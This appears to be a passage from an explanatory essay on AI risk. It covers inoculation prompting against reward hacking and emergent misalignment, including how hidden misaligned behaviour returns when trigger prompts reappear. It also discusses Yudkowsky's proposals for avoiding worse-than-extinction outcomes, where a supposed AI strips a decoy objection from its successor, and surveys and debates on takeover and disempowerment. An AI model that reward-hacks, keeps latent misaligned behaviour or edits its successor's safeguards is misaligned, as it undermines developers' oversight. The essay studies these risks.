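Inoculation prompting is a way to stop models from acting like villains after a small amount of bad training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then removed it before testing the model. In one experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when tested. The team suggests that the instruction made the Spanish less surprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

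The method also reduced emergent misalignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which led the research, says Anthropic found the method effective against reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, and against the broader misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

But the unwanted behaviour can return. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on models whose training would otherwise lead them to identify as Adolf Hitler. One inoculation prompt prevented this completely in ordinary use, but when the team put the prompt back, the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time. With a different prompt, inoculated models still gave misaligned answers to 6% of general questions, compared with 11% for uninoculated models. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a prompt mentioning quarantine raised one measure of misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51. Even prompts that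 negated the original instruction often brought out the bad behaviour.

Researchers have tried to close this loophole. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the English instruction with a new token and removed it before deployment, so users could not easily trigger the behaviour. This worked against reward hacking but failed against flattery and harassment. They concluded that the method hid the harmful behaviour without deleting it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used the inoculation prompt only for examples that might be harmful, and trained on clearly safe ones with a variety of other prompts. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, this reduced the leakage to about the level seen after training on clean data.

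Inoculation has more experimental support than the other two proposals, but the experiments concern bad behaviour in current models, not suffering on a vast scale. If a villain remains hidden in a powerful AI, an unusual situation could bring it out, and developers can't test every situation in advance.

### Keeping the worst outcomes far away

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argued that AI designers should stay well away from "hyperexistential" risks, meaning outcomes worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He wanted the AI's design to be so different from any design that would cause such an outcome that no simple error could turn one into the other. An AI with a perfect description of human values fails this test, as Tomasik's flipped-sign case shows. A blackmailer could also use the description to learn what to threaten.

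Yudkowsky considered giving the AI a decoy. Suppose it considers nothing worse than a sheet of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. If the sign of its utility function flipped, it would fill the universe with these sheets, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips. But he thought the AI would realize that the sheets were a danger only because it objected to them, and would remove the objection when it built a successor. A surrogate goal works in a similar way, so an AI might have a reason to remove that too.

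His preferred solution was to build early AIs for limited tasks and never give them a complete account of human values. People labelling examples for such an AI would mark death and fates worse than death as equally "bad". Even if the sign of its goal were flipped, the AI would have no description of the worst fates to aim for.

Yudkowsky's advice rests on an argument rather than experimental evidence, and it is hard to apply to today's language models. They learn from human writing, which describes cruelty and misery in great detail, and emergent misalignment suggests that a little bad training can lead them to act on what they learned.

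The advice may also conflict with efforts to prevent extinction. An AI that learned little about human values might be less likely to care even slightly about people, and slight care could be what keeps them alive after a takeover. Which outcome people worry about most could therefore change how they build the AI. Those mainly worried about extinction might want to teach it as much as possible about human values, while those mainly worried about suffering might want to leave much of that out.

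### Where people want more effort

In February 2026, organizers surveyed people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. This question has the same flaw as the AI Impacts question. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment significantly likely. Another wouldn't count humanity as disempowered if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future.

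Survey respondents also said whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into particular problems, on a scale from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". The average was +0.78 for AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. The average was +0.51 for work on better futures and −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover.

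The last score is close to zero. If everyone answered, a margin of only about eight people choosing "less" over "more" would produce it. It also combines opposing views, since respondents who gave even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. Attendees may still have thought misaligned AI was important, because a person can consider a problem the most serious and still think it already gets enough attention relative to others.

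Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that the organizers had chosen guests partly because they shared a particular set of views. He said the organizers' reading list, set before the poll, included widely read memos in which prominent people recommended more work on AI-enabled human takeover. He guessed the guests represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also thought the poll question was confusing, since some people may have voted to expand everything while others assumed a fixed budget.

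One of the organizers replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the memos on risks from aligned AI were popular with the guests themselves. Another critic said the survey should have included more of the leading opponents of the consensus. These objections are good reasons not to treat the scores as the field's opinion, but the results show that dozens of people who take extinction seriously want more work on futures in which humans survive.

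In the *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), held from 17 to 23 March, users of the EA Forum, a website about doing the most good, debated a related choice. They considered whether additional work should go to reducing the chance of "our extinction" or to increasing the value of futures "where we survive". The organizers defined "our" as covering all intelligent life from Earth, so an AI takeover that killed every human would not count as extinction. Preventing it would count as improving a future in which "we" survive.

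One participant accordingly counted almost all existential risk from AI on the better-futures side of the debate, "even if all the humans die". Another put the chance of extinction, as the organizers defined it, well below 1%. Someone who favoured better futures might therefore have mainly wanted to stop AI from killing people, so the debate can't show how much weight human extinction deserves. David Manheim questioned whether improving the future was tractable.

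### Is it misleading to say everyone will die?

A commenter on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that the distinction between death and disempowerment matters a great deal in public discussion, because most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Yudkowsky had been saying on podcasts that everyone would almost certainly die. The commenter argued that saying this is deceptive if the speaker believes many people would probably survive, and compared it to climate activists claiming that missing the latest emissions target would soon kill 100% of humanity.

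The commenter also thought the claim needed especially careful checking because it was convenient for Soares. He cares most about what happens to the universe, but the prospect of death is more likely to persuade other people to support his cause.

Soares replied that he meant death in the ordinary sense, with people's bodies consumed along with those of everyone they love. He saw no need to add that aliens might later buy people's brain scans and revive them, since people who believe in an afterlife still tell their friends that something will kill them. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He also suspected that most people, on reflection, would find that they cared about more than their own and their families' lives.

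Soares is right about the brain scans, since most people would understand "you will die" to include having their body destroyed, even if aliens might later revive a copy. But this doesn't answer the commenter's main point, which is about people who survive the takeover and live on a small share of the AI's resources. Whether "everyone will die" is accurate depends on how likely AIs are to spare people. On Greenblatt's figures, it would be false in about three out of four takeovers, although billions of people might still die.

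Telling people that AI will kill them is deceptive only if the speaker doesn't believe it. Soares sincerely expects ordinary death, so if he is wrong, he is mistaken rather than lying. His confidence is harder to defend. He told Christiano that he doesn't think much about whether an AI would spare people, because he mostly focuses on making the future of the universe wonderful. That focus is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but it is a weak basis for telling the public that they will almost certainly die.

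Some readers had overestimated how much experts agree. One commented on the post that they had thought nearly everyone in the field gave extinction more than a 90% chance if AI was unaligned, and were now confused about what "P(doom)" meant. Another hoped nobody's concern about AI depended on whether it would kill literally everyone, since a takeover would be terrible anyway. But a third thought many newcomers get stuck on why an AI would kill people at all.

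People on both sides could honestly say that a takeover might kill everyone, and that any survivors would probably lose control of their future for good. This is less dramatic than saying everyone will die, but it helps anyone who has to judge a company's or government's plans for AI. Somebody who has heard only about extinction might accept a promise that everyone will live in comfort without asking who will hold power.
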